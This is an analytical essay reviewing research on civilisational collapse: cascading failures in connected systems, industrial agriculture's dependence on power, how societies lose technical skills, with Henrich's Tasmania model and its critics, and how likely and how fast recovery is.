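Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes, as Kemp acknowledges, that nearly everyone who lived during these five thousand years is missing from the historical record. This is a problem for a theory about how ordinary people responded to their rulers. *The people's history of collapse*, on a blog that reviews research on collapse, finds that Kemp's conclusions agree with other work linking inequality to fragility and democratic participation to resilience. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because much of the research draws on the same databases.

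Some of Kemp's conditions have grown stronger. An unhappy farmer in an early state could often move beyond its reach, but almost all habitable land now belongs to some state, and only governments have nuclear weapons. But industrial states also return much of what they collect through schools, hospitals and pensions, and people who rely on these services have a reason to keep the state going. According to Smaje, Kemp credits these gains mainly to popular pressure rather than generous rulers. Extraction can still weaken a government, but we don't know how much it does so in a modern welfare state.

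### Failures that spread

The fourth explanation concerns the links between societies. *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (Centeno and colleagues, 2015) describes the modern world as tightly coupled flows of goods, money, people and information. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the others before anyone can stop it. For example, a factory closes because its supplier has closed, its workers cut their spending, and its bank stops lending to other firms.

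The danger can increase suddenly. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is less than one. With R at 0.5 the total is two failures, and with R at 0.9 it is ten. Once R reaches one, there is no such limit, and a single failure can bring down much of the network. People who have seen only small disruptions may not notice how close R is to one.

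Trade networks often have a few very large suppliers, so they can withstand the loss of a small supplier more easily than the loss of a large one. If a small wheat exporter has a bad year, its customers can buy elsewhere, but if one of the largest stops selling, all its customers need a new supplier at once and there may not be enough wheat to go round. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that many researchers describe the world's food system as "robust, yet fragile" for this reason. Trade in fertiliser is concentrated in the same way.

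The Late Bronze Age is the usual ancient example, because its states depended on each other for copper and tin and many of them fell within a few decades. But Davies notes that most archaeologists think these states were already under pressure, and that the loss of trade may have been a result of the collapse rather than a cause. Phoenicia and Cyprus belonged to the same trade network and prospered afterwards.

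Modern financial crises are better evidence that failures spread. A panic in 1873 was the first to affect the whole world, according to Davies, and the Great Depression hurt parts of China, India and Africa more than it hurt the United States. The system recovered both times, partly because people changed the rules while the damage was spreading. A fixed R leaves out this ability to respond.

Tight connection is the only one of the four causes that has clearly become stronger. Davies distinguishes how far trade reaches from how much of daily life depends on it. In the seventeenth century, silver and sugar crossed the oceans, but most people still lived on what their own region produced. Cold weather contributed to crises in both Europe and China in the 1640s, but neither did much to cause the other. Today a failure in one region can directly cause a failure in another.

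### Five regions and one shared shock

The effect of connection is easiest to see in a world of five regions, each with one main state. If those states last 298 years on average, as in Ciliberti's data, and their risk is constant, each has a chance of 1 − exp(−100/298), or 28.5%, of ending within a century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all five end in the same century is

0.285 × 0.285 × 0.285 × 0.285 × 0.285 = 0.0019

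or about 0.2%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance per century of a shock that ends all five together. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0019 = 0.052

or 5.2%. More than 96% of that comes from the shared shock. Halving the separate risk to every region would reduce the total only to 5.0%, so better data on the lifespans of individual states would be of almost no help in estimating it.

Connection could also make each region safer, because regions can help one another through local disasters. The next table compares the five separate regions with five connected ones, assuming connection cuts each region's own risk to 10% but introduces the shared shock.

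| Over one century | Separate regions | Connected regions |
|---|---|---|
| Each region's own chance of ending | 28.5% | 10% |
| Chance of a shock that ends all five | 0% | 5% |
| Average number of regions that end | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance that at least one ends | 81% | 44% |
| Chance that all five end | 0.2% | 5.0% |

In the connected world, regions end half as often, but the chance of losing all of them is about 27 times higher. Someone who counted only how often regions ended would conclude that the world had become safer.

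Davies believes this is roughly what has happened. Wars between great powers have become less frequent over the past few centuries but far larger. Financial panics once happened roughly every ten years and had few lasting effects, but they are now rarer and more damaging. Smaje finds the same argument in Kemp's book, that societies collapse less often than they used to while the risk of a general collapse grows.

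The historical evidence for "rarer but worse" is thinner than this agreement suggests. The period from 1914 to 1945 is the only crisis before our own time that Davies confidently calls global. Industry and science survived its two world wars and depression, and much of the world was richer than ever within a generation. One case that ended well cannot show how bad the next would be. The absence of a worse crisis is not very reassuring either, because a shock with a 5% chance per century would have had a 93% chance of not happening in the past 150 years.

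The 5% is only an assumption, and a shock could reach every region without causing any to collapse. Davies puts the chance of a natural pandemic as severe as the Black Death at about 0.3% a year, or 26% in a century. For such pandemics alone to produce the 5%, about one in five would have to cause all five regions to collapse. Europe's states survived the Black Death, so one in five seems high for medieval societies. The share for modern societies would depend on whether people could keep essential supplies moving.

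### What protects an industrial society, and what exposes it

A modern country has defences that no ancient state had. If its harvest fails, it can buy food from another continent. Scientists identified the virus that causes Covid-19 within weeks and had vaccines against it within a year, although most vaccines take much longer. Libraries and computers in many countries hold copies of the same technical knowledge. Governments can borrow enormous sums in an emergency. Davies credits a combination of wealth, inventiveness and free institutions with solving many serious problems since about 1720, any of which might have become a crisis.

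Several of these strengths also create weaknesses. Trade makes countries richer by letting them specialise, but it leaves fewer places able to produce everything they need. Firms also save money by keeping small stocks and having parts arrive just before they need them. Davies argues that this lack of slack means fairly minor shocks can halt production. Davies also contrasts the failure of health systems during Covid-19 with how simpler systems coped with the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but the comparison is weak because Covid-19 killed far more people.

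Food production is the clearest example of this exposure. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to maize, rice, soybeans and wheat if electricity failed worldwide and stayed off. A severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic deadly enough to keep workers at home might cause such a failure. Repairs could be slow because large transformers take one to two years to make. Without power, factories would stop producing fertiliser, pesticides and fuel.

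To estimate the effect, the team mapped current yields around the world and used a statistical model to relate them to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and growing conditions. They then reduced the industrial inputs in the model. In the first year, while farmers rationed stored supplies, yields fell by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once stocks had run out, yields were down 35 to 48%. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

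The four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat, so a loss of 35 to 48% would remove between a fifth and just over a quarter of the world's calories even if every other food were unaffected. People could make up some of the shortfall by eating maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But the world would also have to move food from places with a surplus to places without, with little fuel to do so.

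The model overstates the losses in some ways and understates them in others. It describes a worst case, and a real disaster might leave many power grids working. But it also compares places that farm differently today, and a farmer who has always ploughed with oxen is much better prepared than one whose tractor has just run out of diesel, because few farmers in highly mechanised countries still have draught animals or know how to work them. Moersdorf and colleagues also lacked the data to include improved crop varieties, and think this probably makes their estimate of the losses too low.

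No ancient collapse closely parallels the vulnerability that Moersdorf and colleagues describe. A solar storm would not have harmed a Roman farm. When long-distance trade failed in the fifth century, farmers became poorer, but most already grew food without imported supplies. The vulnerability developed mostly during the twentieth century, so it could not have affected the historical rate of collapse.

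Nuclear weapons are another reason the comparison with ancient collapses fails. A failing ancient state could burn its neighbours' cities, but it couldn't damage every continent. Kemp counts around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads and at least a dozen times the world came close to nuclear war. Kemp also lists newer and more speculative dangers, including engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. The Soviet Union's break-up in 1991 is reassuring, because it had thousands of warheads and nobody used any of them. But that break-up was mostly peaceful, and a nuclear state that collapsed during a war might end very differently.

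### The fragile world hypothesis

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) asks whether technological progress makes this kind of fragility inevitable. Manheim builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued technological progress will eventually produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation very likely unless people govern themselves far better. Bostrom's examples are mostly single inventions, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. Manheim argues that a civilisation could become this vulnerable without such an invention, as its ordinary systems grow too complicated and interdependent to withstand a serious failure.

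A company that holds spare stock or keeps an old method in use pays for it every year, but in a disaster most of the benefit would go to others. Competition therefore favours companies that cut these costs. Each cut may be sensible on its own, and the system usually keeps working, so nobody notices how much protection has gone. If dependence on such systems grows faster than people's ability to make them safe, the world will become more fragile even as daily life becomes more reliable.

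The hypothesis does not require farmland to run short or a neighbour to invade, and it would explain why crises might become rarer and worse. But it gives no rate, and the trend is not certain. Governments can pay for grain reserves, protect transformers or require banks to hold more capital, and some have done so after failures. Complexity also doesn't always bring danger. Flying has become far safer since the 1950s, even though airliners have become far more complicated.

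Aviation became safer partly because people could study thousands of accidents and change later aircraft. The global economy has had only a handful of partial failures, such as the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic, and no complete one. Whether Manheim is right depends largely on how much people can learn from partial failures before a larger one happens.

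## How technical knowledge is lost

A severe failure could also destroy some existing technical knowledge. The texts that record a technique may disappear. The skill may be lost because the people who had it died or stopped practising, even if written instructions survive. Or the customers and supplies that made the technique worthwhile may disappear, so people give it up well before they forget it. One loss often leads to another, but it matters which comes first, because saving books would not have helped a potter who had nobody left to sell to.

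### A script, a potter's wheel and a concrete

Mycenaean scribes wrote Greek in Linear B, a script of about ninety syllable signs with extra symbols for goods such as sheep and oil. They used it almost entirely for palace accounts. At Pylos, one of the best-documented palaces, scholars have identified only a few dozen writers by their handwriting. After the palaces burned around 1200 BC, nobody needed the accounts and no new scribes learned the signs. As far as anyone knows, mainland Greece then had no writing for about four hundred years.

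The fires that destroyed the Mycenaean palaces baked thousands of clay tablets hard, so many of the texts survived underground, but nobody could read their script, Linear B, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. On Cyprus, people kept a related script and wrote Greek in it until about the third century BC. Writing returned to mainland Greece in the eighth century BC, when Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. The Greek alphabet had only about two dozen signs, and people soon used it for verses, laws, and jokes on drinking cups, so writing no longer depended on palaces employing scribes.

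In Roman Britain, large potteries in Oxfordshire, the Nene valley and elsewhere threw pots on fast wheels, fired them in kilns and sold them across whole regions. These industries ended early in the fifth century, within a few decades of the end of Roman rule. For the next three hundred years, people shaped their pots by hand, and in much of the north and west they hardly used pottery at all. Early in the eighth century, potters at Ipswich began to make kiln-fired pots on a slow turntable. The fast wheel came back to eastern England only in the late ninth century.

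Potters in northern Gaul and the Rhineland kept using the wheel while it was absent from Britain, and families in Kent sometimes buried their dead with wheel-thrown bottles from across the Channel. Potters in Britain could therefore have relearned the technique, and the best explanation for why they went so long without it is a lack of customers. A wheel and a kiln pay for themselves only if a potter can sell a great many pots, which takes towns, safe roads and buyers with income to spare. A household that needs six pots a year can make them by hand. After two generations of handmade pots, probably nobody in Britain could have taught someone else to use the wheel.

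Roman builders made harbour concrete by mixing lime with volcanic ash, most famously from the Bay of Naples, and packing the mixture and lumps of rock into wooden forms on the seabed. The concrete set under water, and for centuries afterwards seawater reacted with the ash to form minerals that strengthened it. At Caesarea, in what is now Israel, King Herod's builders used ash shipped about 2,000 km from Italy.

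The architect Vitruvius wrote down the recipe for Roman harbour concrete in the first century BC (two parts volcanic ash to one part lime), and monks copied the book through the Middle Ages, so the text survived. But people stopped building enormous harbours and shipping ash in bulk, and there were no longer crews who knew how to place the mixture. Builders went on using simpler lime mortars. Later engineers returned to volcanic ash for some underwater work. John Smeaton tested limes that set in water for the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, and Portland cement followed in the nineteenth century.

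Portland cement differs from the Roman material, and scientists have worked out much of why the Roman material lasts so well only in recent decades. Modern engineers could make Roman concrete but mostly choose not to, partly because it hardens slowly, so calling it a "lost secret" is an exaggeration. In all three cases, people stopped needing the technique before they forgot how to do it.

### Iron at Aldborough

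If a shrinking market explains the loss of the potter's wheel, techniques that everyone still needed should have lasted better. Ironworking is a good test, because farmers cannot easily do without knives, axes and ploughs. Some historians have described the end of Roman rule in Britain, around AD 410, as a total economic collapse that would have ended metalworking.

For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) drilled a core of sediment almost six metres long from an old channel of the River Ure in North Yorkshire. The channel lies 500 metres from a Roman town where smiths had worked iron on a large scale with coal. Floods slowly covered the channel in mud, which trapped metal pollution from smelting and smithing. The team measured 56 elements in the upper part of the core. They compared iron, lead and silver with titanium,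 which comes from natural dust, to separate pollution from ordinary changes in the soil.

The core agrees well with written records for the years after 1100. Lead pollution fell in the 1530s, when Henry VIII closed the monasteries and salvaged lead flooded the market, and iron pollution fell sharply around the time of the Black Death. This agreement gives some reason to trust the earlier layers, where no such records exist.

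Those layers show only a slight dip in iron in the early to mid-fifth century, then a continuous rise until the middle of the sixth. Lead smelting continued on a small scale, and workers still selected their ores and burned coal as the Romans had. Iron and lead both fell sharply in the later sixth century, possibly because of plague. By about 900, iron pollution was more than double its later medieval level.

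The dating is the weak point, with a wide margin of error before 1100, partly because one radiocarbon date, from very near the sixth-century layers, did not fit the rest. Only about nine centimetres of mud cover the period from the mid-fourth century to the early or mid-sixth. Each two-centimetre sample therefore spans roughly forty years, and the evidence for the whole fifth century comes from two or three samples. They make a break of several generations unlikely, but a ten-year break could easily have left no trace.

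The core is also evidence from only one district, which had plenty of ore. Loveluck and colleagues describe surviving "islands" of metal producers and mention a similar community in the Ardennes. So metalworking did not stop everywhere in Britain when Roman rule ended, although it may have stopped in places that relied on distant suppliers. A smith with local ore and fuel could go on selling to neighbours, a much smaller market than the Oxfordshire potters had needed.

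### How a small population could lose a skill

A skill that people still want might also decay if too few of them practise it. Henrich (2004) proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they described a Tasmanian toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland had most of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. Climate does not seem to explain the difference, because the people of Tierra del Fuego,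 where the climate is similar but harsher, used nets, bows, bone tools and sewn clothing.

In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The model has three quantities:

- A is the loss in copying, meaning how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill.
- B is how widely the learners' results spread.
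- N is the number of learners.

The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results. In a group with this distribution, the best of N people is on average B × ln N above the group's mean. Those who copy the best person end up, on average, A − 0.577B below that person. (The average loss is smaller than A because the few very good results pull the mean up.) The change in average skill each generation is the gain from choosing the best person to copy, minus the loss in copying:

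B ln N − (A − 0.577B) = −A + B(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = A/B − 0.577. The smallest population that can maintain the skill is therefore

N* = exp(A/B − 0.577)

For a skill with A/B = 7, this is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. With fewer learners than that, average skill falls every generation. Harder skills have a higher A/B and need many more people:

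| Difficulty of the skill (A/B) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 if the oldest people are also left out. A pool of 1,000 can maintain skills with a difficulty ratio (A/B) of up to about 7.5. If the pool had been 4,000 while the land bridge existed, it could have maintained skills up to about 8.9. After Tasmania was isolated, skills between those two levels would have slowly declined while easier ones kept improving. This fits the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became finer as bone tools disappeared.

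But nobody has measured A or B for a Tasmanian bone tool or a mainland fishing net, so the fit shows only that isolation could have caused the losses. The logarithm also limits the effect of population size. Halving the number of learners always reduces the yearly or generational gain by 0.69B, whether the group started with a thousand or a million. For most skills in a large population, that would slow improvement without reversing it.

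### Tests on islands and in the laboratory

Islands are a good place to test the model because the sea limits how much people can borrow from their neighbours. Kline and Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compared the marine foraging tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, where 8,000 people had fewer kinds of tool than the 1,500 on Tikopia. With only ten cases, the result depends heavily on a few of them.

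*Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game. The net was harder to draw but earned more. Over 15 rounds, players could see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. By the last round, some groups, mostly small ones, were drawing only arrowheads.

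A group of sixteen has many more chances than one person to include someone who can still draw a net. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) therefore reanalysed the data to test whether large groups had kept the net as often as their size would predict, and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) argued that this calculation misjudged how one person would do alone. It estimated that a single player had an 80% chance of drawing only arrowheads by the end. If players acted independently, the chance that nobody in a group of n would draw a net is then 0.8ⁿ.

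| Group size | Number of groups | Groups that lost the net | Share that lost it | Expected if players acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The differences between the observed and expected shares are small enough that they could be due to chance. Players in larger groups were slightly more likely to draw nets, but that could also be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a skill is less likely to be lost when more people have it, but weak evidence that people learn better in larger groups.

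*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a later experiment in which participants made paper planes after studying earlier designs. Flight distances improved over successive generations when each person learned from one earlier maker, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

### Objections to the model

Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) points to two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex tools although each could draw on only a few hundred people. Across hunter-gatherer groups, Read found that tool complexity depended on the risk of failing to find food and on how often people moved, not on population size.

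Inuit groups of a few hundred people maintained complex tools for a long time, but a single epidemic could kill the people who knew how to make some of them. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak and the bow in the nineteenth century after an epidemic killed many of their older members. They relearned both from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) criticises both the model linking population size to skill and the Tasmanian example. The model assumes that learners copy the best person, but studies of small societies suggest that people mostly learn from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or copied whatever most people did, population size had no such effect. A group that became worse at fishing with nets might practise more or accept a smaller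 catch instead of giving up nets.

Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets and build seaworthy bark canoes, which was harder. Henrich accepts that many of the other tools on his list may never have existed on the island. Some archaeologists also doubt that Tasmanians ever caught fish, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have come from the stomachs of seals.

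Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported the model. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool and more complex tools. But larger societies also have more full-time specialists, who get more practice, and this could explain even these results.

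Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and from experts later. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from their fathers, but they also learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. The original model already allowed for this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, average skill changes at p times the original rate, and the population needed to keep skill from falling stays the same. But this version assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent, which seems optimistic for a difficult skill.

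The reply's best point is that N is the number of people who share know-how, which for groups that trade and intermarry can be far larger than one tribe. Most of the negative studies took their population figures from a single source, which counted nine neighbouring Shoshone groups separately. That source was also unreliable. Of its figures for 15 groups in western North America, only one matched a careful review of the census evidence, and it gave 360 people for a group that the review put at 3,900.

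Unmeasured contact between groups is a serious problem for the negative studies, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can blame it for almost any failure. The later paper *Expanding the causal menu* still reports that more than two-thirds of tests do not support the theory, and that risk is a better predictor among hunter-gatherers. The reply deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper, so it did not answer the objection about bone points in detail.

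Losing one small skill can matter because other skills depend on it. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too. The loss of bone tools in Tasmania may have had a similar effect, since people probably used them to make warm clothing. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a skill is at risk when few people have it and they have no contact with others who do, though Tasmania is weak evidence for this.

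### What protects industrial techniques

Industrial knowledge is very well protected against the loss of texts, since a disaster that destroyed every library would probably leave few survivors. Digital records are less secure because reading them requires electricity and working computers.

Texts leave out much of what skilled people know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, such as how a weld should look as it cools. Henrich and colleagues argue that tacit knowledge helps explain why larger cities produce more inventions, because nobody can simply write it down and send it elsewhere. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and every team that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

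The United States lost the ability to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it used in some of its nuclear warheads. Production stopped around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, most of the experienced staff had left, and the original plant no longer existed. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the process needed, and that modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known the impurity was important, so even thorough records would have left it out.

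Surviving objects can help people recover techniques that texts don't adequately describe. Weavers in Tonga lost a sophisticated technique after European contact and have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum collection. Reconstruction is easier for a woven cloth, which shows how the threads cross, than for a computer chip, which shows almost nothing about the machines that made it.

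A modern factory depends on specialised suppliers, who depend on suppliers of their own. One Dutch company, ASML, builds nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys their mirrors from a single German firm. Such a machine is useless if one essential part is missing.

Suppose a product needs 100 separate skills, and each has a 99% chance of surviving a disaster. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 100 survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that people in three separate places have each skill, and each place has a 90% chance of keeping it. The probability that all three places lose a given skill is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the chance that all 100 skills survive rises to about 90%. A shock that hit all three places together would remove most of that benefit.

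### Which past losses resemble ours

British pottery is the most useful of the historical cases. It shows that a fairly simple technique can disappear for centuries, even while people a short voyage away still use it, because the large market that supported it has collapsed. Many industrial products need far larger markets than Roman pots did. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is viable only if it can sell to much of the world, so a long collapse of trade could close it even if every engineer survived. The engineers' skills would also be lost after a few decades without work.

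The loss of Linear B is reasonable evidence about techniques that a few specialists practise for one kind of employer, as the makers of Fogbank did. It is weak evidence about reading and writing today, which billions of people can do and use for almost everything. Roman concrete is a reason not to rely on archives, since monastery libraries held Vitruvius's recipe for centuries and nobody used it to build a harbour in that time.

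Tasmania is the least informative case for a technological civilisation, even if Henrich was right that its people lost skills because their population was small and isolated. They had no writing and no outside contact for ten thousand years, and the world now has about two million times as many people as the island did. Henrich's model could still apply to very specialised work, because the population in the model includes only people who learn a particular skill from one another. For some industrial processes, that may be a few hundred people at one or two companies.

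Aldborough is more encouraging, because it suggests that people can preserve an essential technique when their state collapses if they have the materials nearby. But smiths needed little beyond ore, fuel and clay, and could make most of their own tools. No ancient technique depended on hundreds of specialised suppliers in dozens of countries, so the historical record has no example of such a network failing.

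## Whether collapsed societies recover, and what that means for the long run

The fast potter's wheel disappeared from England for more than four centuries, and writing disappeared from mainland Greece for about as long, but both came back. Gaps of that length would hardly matter over a hundred thousand years. An unrecoverable collapse, after which humanity survives but never regains a technological civilisation, can happen only once.

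Suppose that collapses happen at a constant rate of c per year and that a fraction q of them are unrecoverable. Unrecoverable collapses then happen at a rate of c × q, and the chance that none has happened by time t is

exp(−cqt)

If there is one collapse per 1,000 years and q is 1%, an unrecoverable collapse happens once every 100,000 years on average. The chance of getting through 100,000 years without one is exp(−1), or 37%. The next table uses the same rate of collapse and varies q.

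| Share of collapses that are unrecoverable (q) | Chance of none in 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | In 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Only the product of c and q matters, so halving the share of collapses that are unrecoverable helps as much as halving the number of collapses. Historians can estimate c for regions, though applying those estimates to a global civilisation is a separate problem, but they have no cases from which to estimate q for a global civilisation.

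Even if we took regional recoveries at face value, they would not firmly rule out a q high enough to make long-run survival very unlikely. Suppose historians had studied 50 regional collapses and found that every region recovered. If q were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 50 recoveries in a row. At one collapse per 1,000 years, a q of 6% gives a civilisation a 0.25% chance of lasting 100,000 years.

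### Recovery to what level?

The city of Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s, according to a video script on collapse by the channel A Happier World, which summarises a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. By then Rome had electric trams and radio. Measured by population, the city recovered long after its technology had surpassed that of the emperors' time.

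Hiroshima regained its population within about ten years of the atomic bomb, which killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings. A limited train service was running within days. But the rest of Japan still had railways, engineers and food to send. Nobody rebuilt Cahokia, a city of pyramids, after its people left. Its region recovered, and a much larger city, St Louis, now stands across the river. But the society that built the pyramids did not recover, and St Louis owes almost nothing to it.

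MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, points out that "likelihood of recovery" means little without specifying what was lost and what has to return. Population, industry and political institutions could each recover without the others. For the lifespan of a technological civilisation, the recovery that matters is that of industry and applied science somewhere on Earth.

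### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Some of the broadest evidence on recovery concerns population rather than technology. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. They used the number of radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population, assuming that more people leave more charcoal, bones and seeds. For each region they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth, simulated a thousand sets of dates from it, and looked for periods when the real record fell clearly below the simulated ones. They found 154 such downturns.

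The median length of the 154 downturns was 98 years. About 30% ended within 50 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. Activity fell by more than half in roughly a third of the downturns.

These figures are not full recovery times, because a downturn is counted as over once activity returns to the range that the growth curve predicts. In 133 cases, activity was then still below its level at the start of the downturn. Only about 40% had regained 90% of that level. Often another downturn began before the region had fully recovered.

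To compare recoveries, Riris and colleagues scored each one as

2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

where b is the level of activity at the start, x the lowest point and e the level at the end. A region that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 scores 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. That is close to the median of 0.64, which corresponds to regaining 78% of the loss. The score has an odd feature, because a region also loses points for ending above where it began. One that fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 150 would score −0.11. In central China, Korea and the Caribbean, 39% of downturns have negative scores for this reason, so a low score can hide a very strong recovery.

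Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns suffered shallower ones and recovered better. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The researchers suggest that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened ties with other communities, but call this speculation.

Part of the link between frequency and resistance may come from how they measured frequency rather than from learning. Their published formula divides a downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's length. A region's fourth downturn therefore counts as 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years and as 10 if it lasted 400, although the region's earlier history is the same. Short downturns automatically get high frequencies, and they also have less time to become deep.

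The sample also leaves out regions where researchers had reported no downturns, which matters more for estimating how often populations fell than for studying how they recovered. The study does show that prehistoric populations usually began growing again within a century or two, without help from any state, but it contains no case in which people had to rebuild an industry.

### Adding up the stages

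Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, has roughly estimated how long people would need to get from hunting and gathering back to modern civilisation. The answer is about 5,000 years, the sum of three stages:

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to established farming | 2,000 years | The first such transition in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Histories of 23 regions in Seshat |
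| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in agriculture since about 1500 |

Jehn repeatedly drew a random duration for each stage and added the durations together, which gave a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years. The first stage has a long tail of slow cases because there is so little evidence about it.

The middle stage has the best support. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* found that complexity in its 23 regions tended to follow an S-shaped curve, growing for about 2,500 years before levelling off. For the first stage, Jehn also used the downturns in Riris and colleagues' data, but these are a weak proxy because a farming society recovering from a downturn doesn't have to invent farming. The last stage can go much faster. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could copy countries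 that had already industrialised, which would not be possible after a global collapse.

The estimate also depends on how much people lose in the collapse. If they kept farming, they could skip the first 2,000 years, and if they kept complex pre-industrial states, only the last 500 would remain. The estimate doesn't include the time people might spend waiting for a stage to begin. Humans lived for around 200,000 years before anyone farmed, possibly because the climate was unsuitable. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely within a few thousand years, but finds the step to industry quite uncertain.

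### Farming arose many times and industry once

That last step also worries the philosopher Karim Jebari (2019), in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, a talk that compares cultural with biological evolution. Societies in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so people would probably invent it again, but industrialisation began in only one place. MichaelA (2020) reports in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a discussion of the talk, that Jebari added that China and Bengal seem to have had most of the usual ingredients for an industrial revolution but did not have one. If so, Britain may have industrialised by luck.

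MichaelA replies that industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to invent it. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez makes the same point in a draft from 2019 and 2020, and that research later informed MacAskill's book. The inventions of farming were up to about 5,000 years apart, in regions with little or no contact, whereas British machines reached other continents within decades.

A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose that, from 1760, four other regions would each have taken an average of 5,000 years to industrialise on their own, and that British methods reached all of them within a century. The chance that at least one would have industrialised independently before British methods arrived is 1 − exp(−4 × 100/5,000), or about 8%. We should therefore expect to see only one independent industrial revolution even if industry is fairly easy to invent, so seeing only one is very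 weak evidence for Jebari's view.

The long wait before 1760 is better evidence, although it is hard to interpret. Rodriguez describes blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines in Song China by the twelfth century, and rising trade and coal use in imperial Rome. Both may have come close to industrialising and had bad luck, or they may have stopped because they lacked something rare, such as Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a scientific culture. Economic historians have not agreed on which explanation is right.

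One commenter on MichaelA's discussion argued that industry looks easier to develop than farming, because it arrived only 10,000 years after farming began. MichaelA replied that far more people may have been alive to invent things during those years. Industry might therefore be the harder step if difficulty is measured by the number of people who lived before it was developed, rather than by years.

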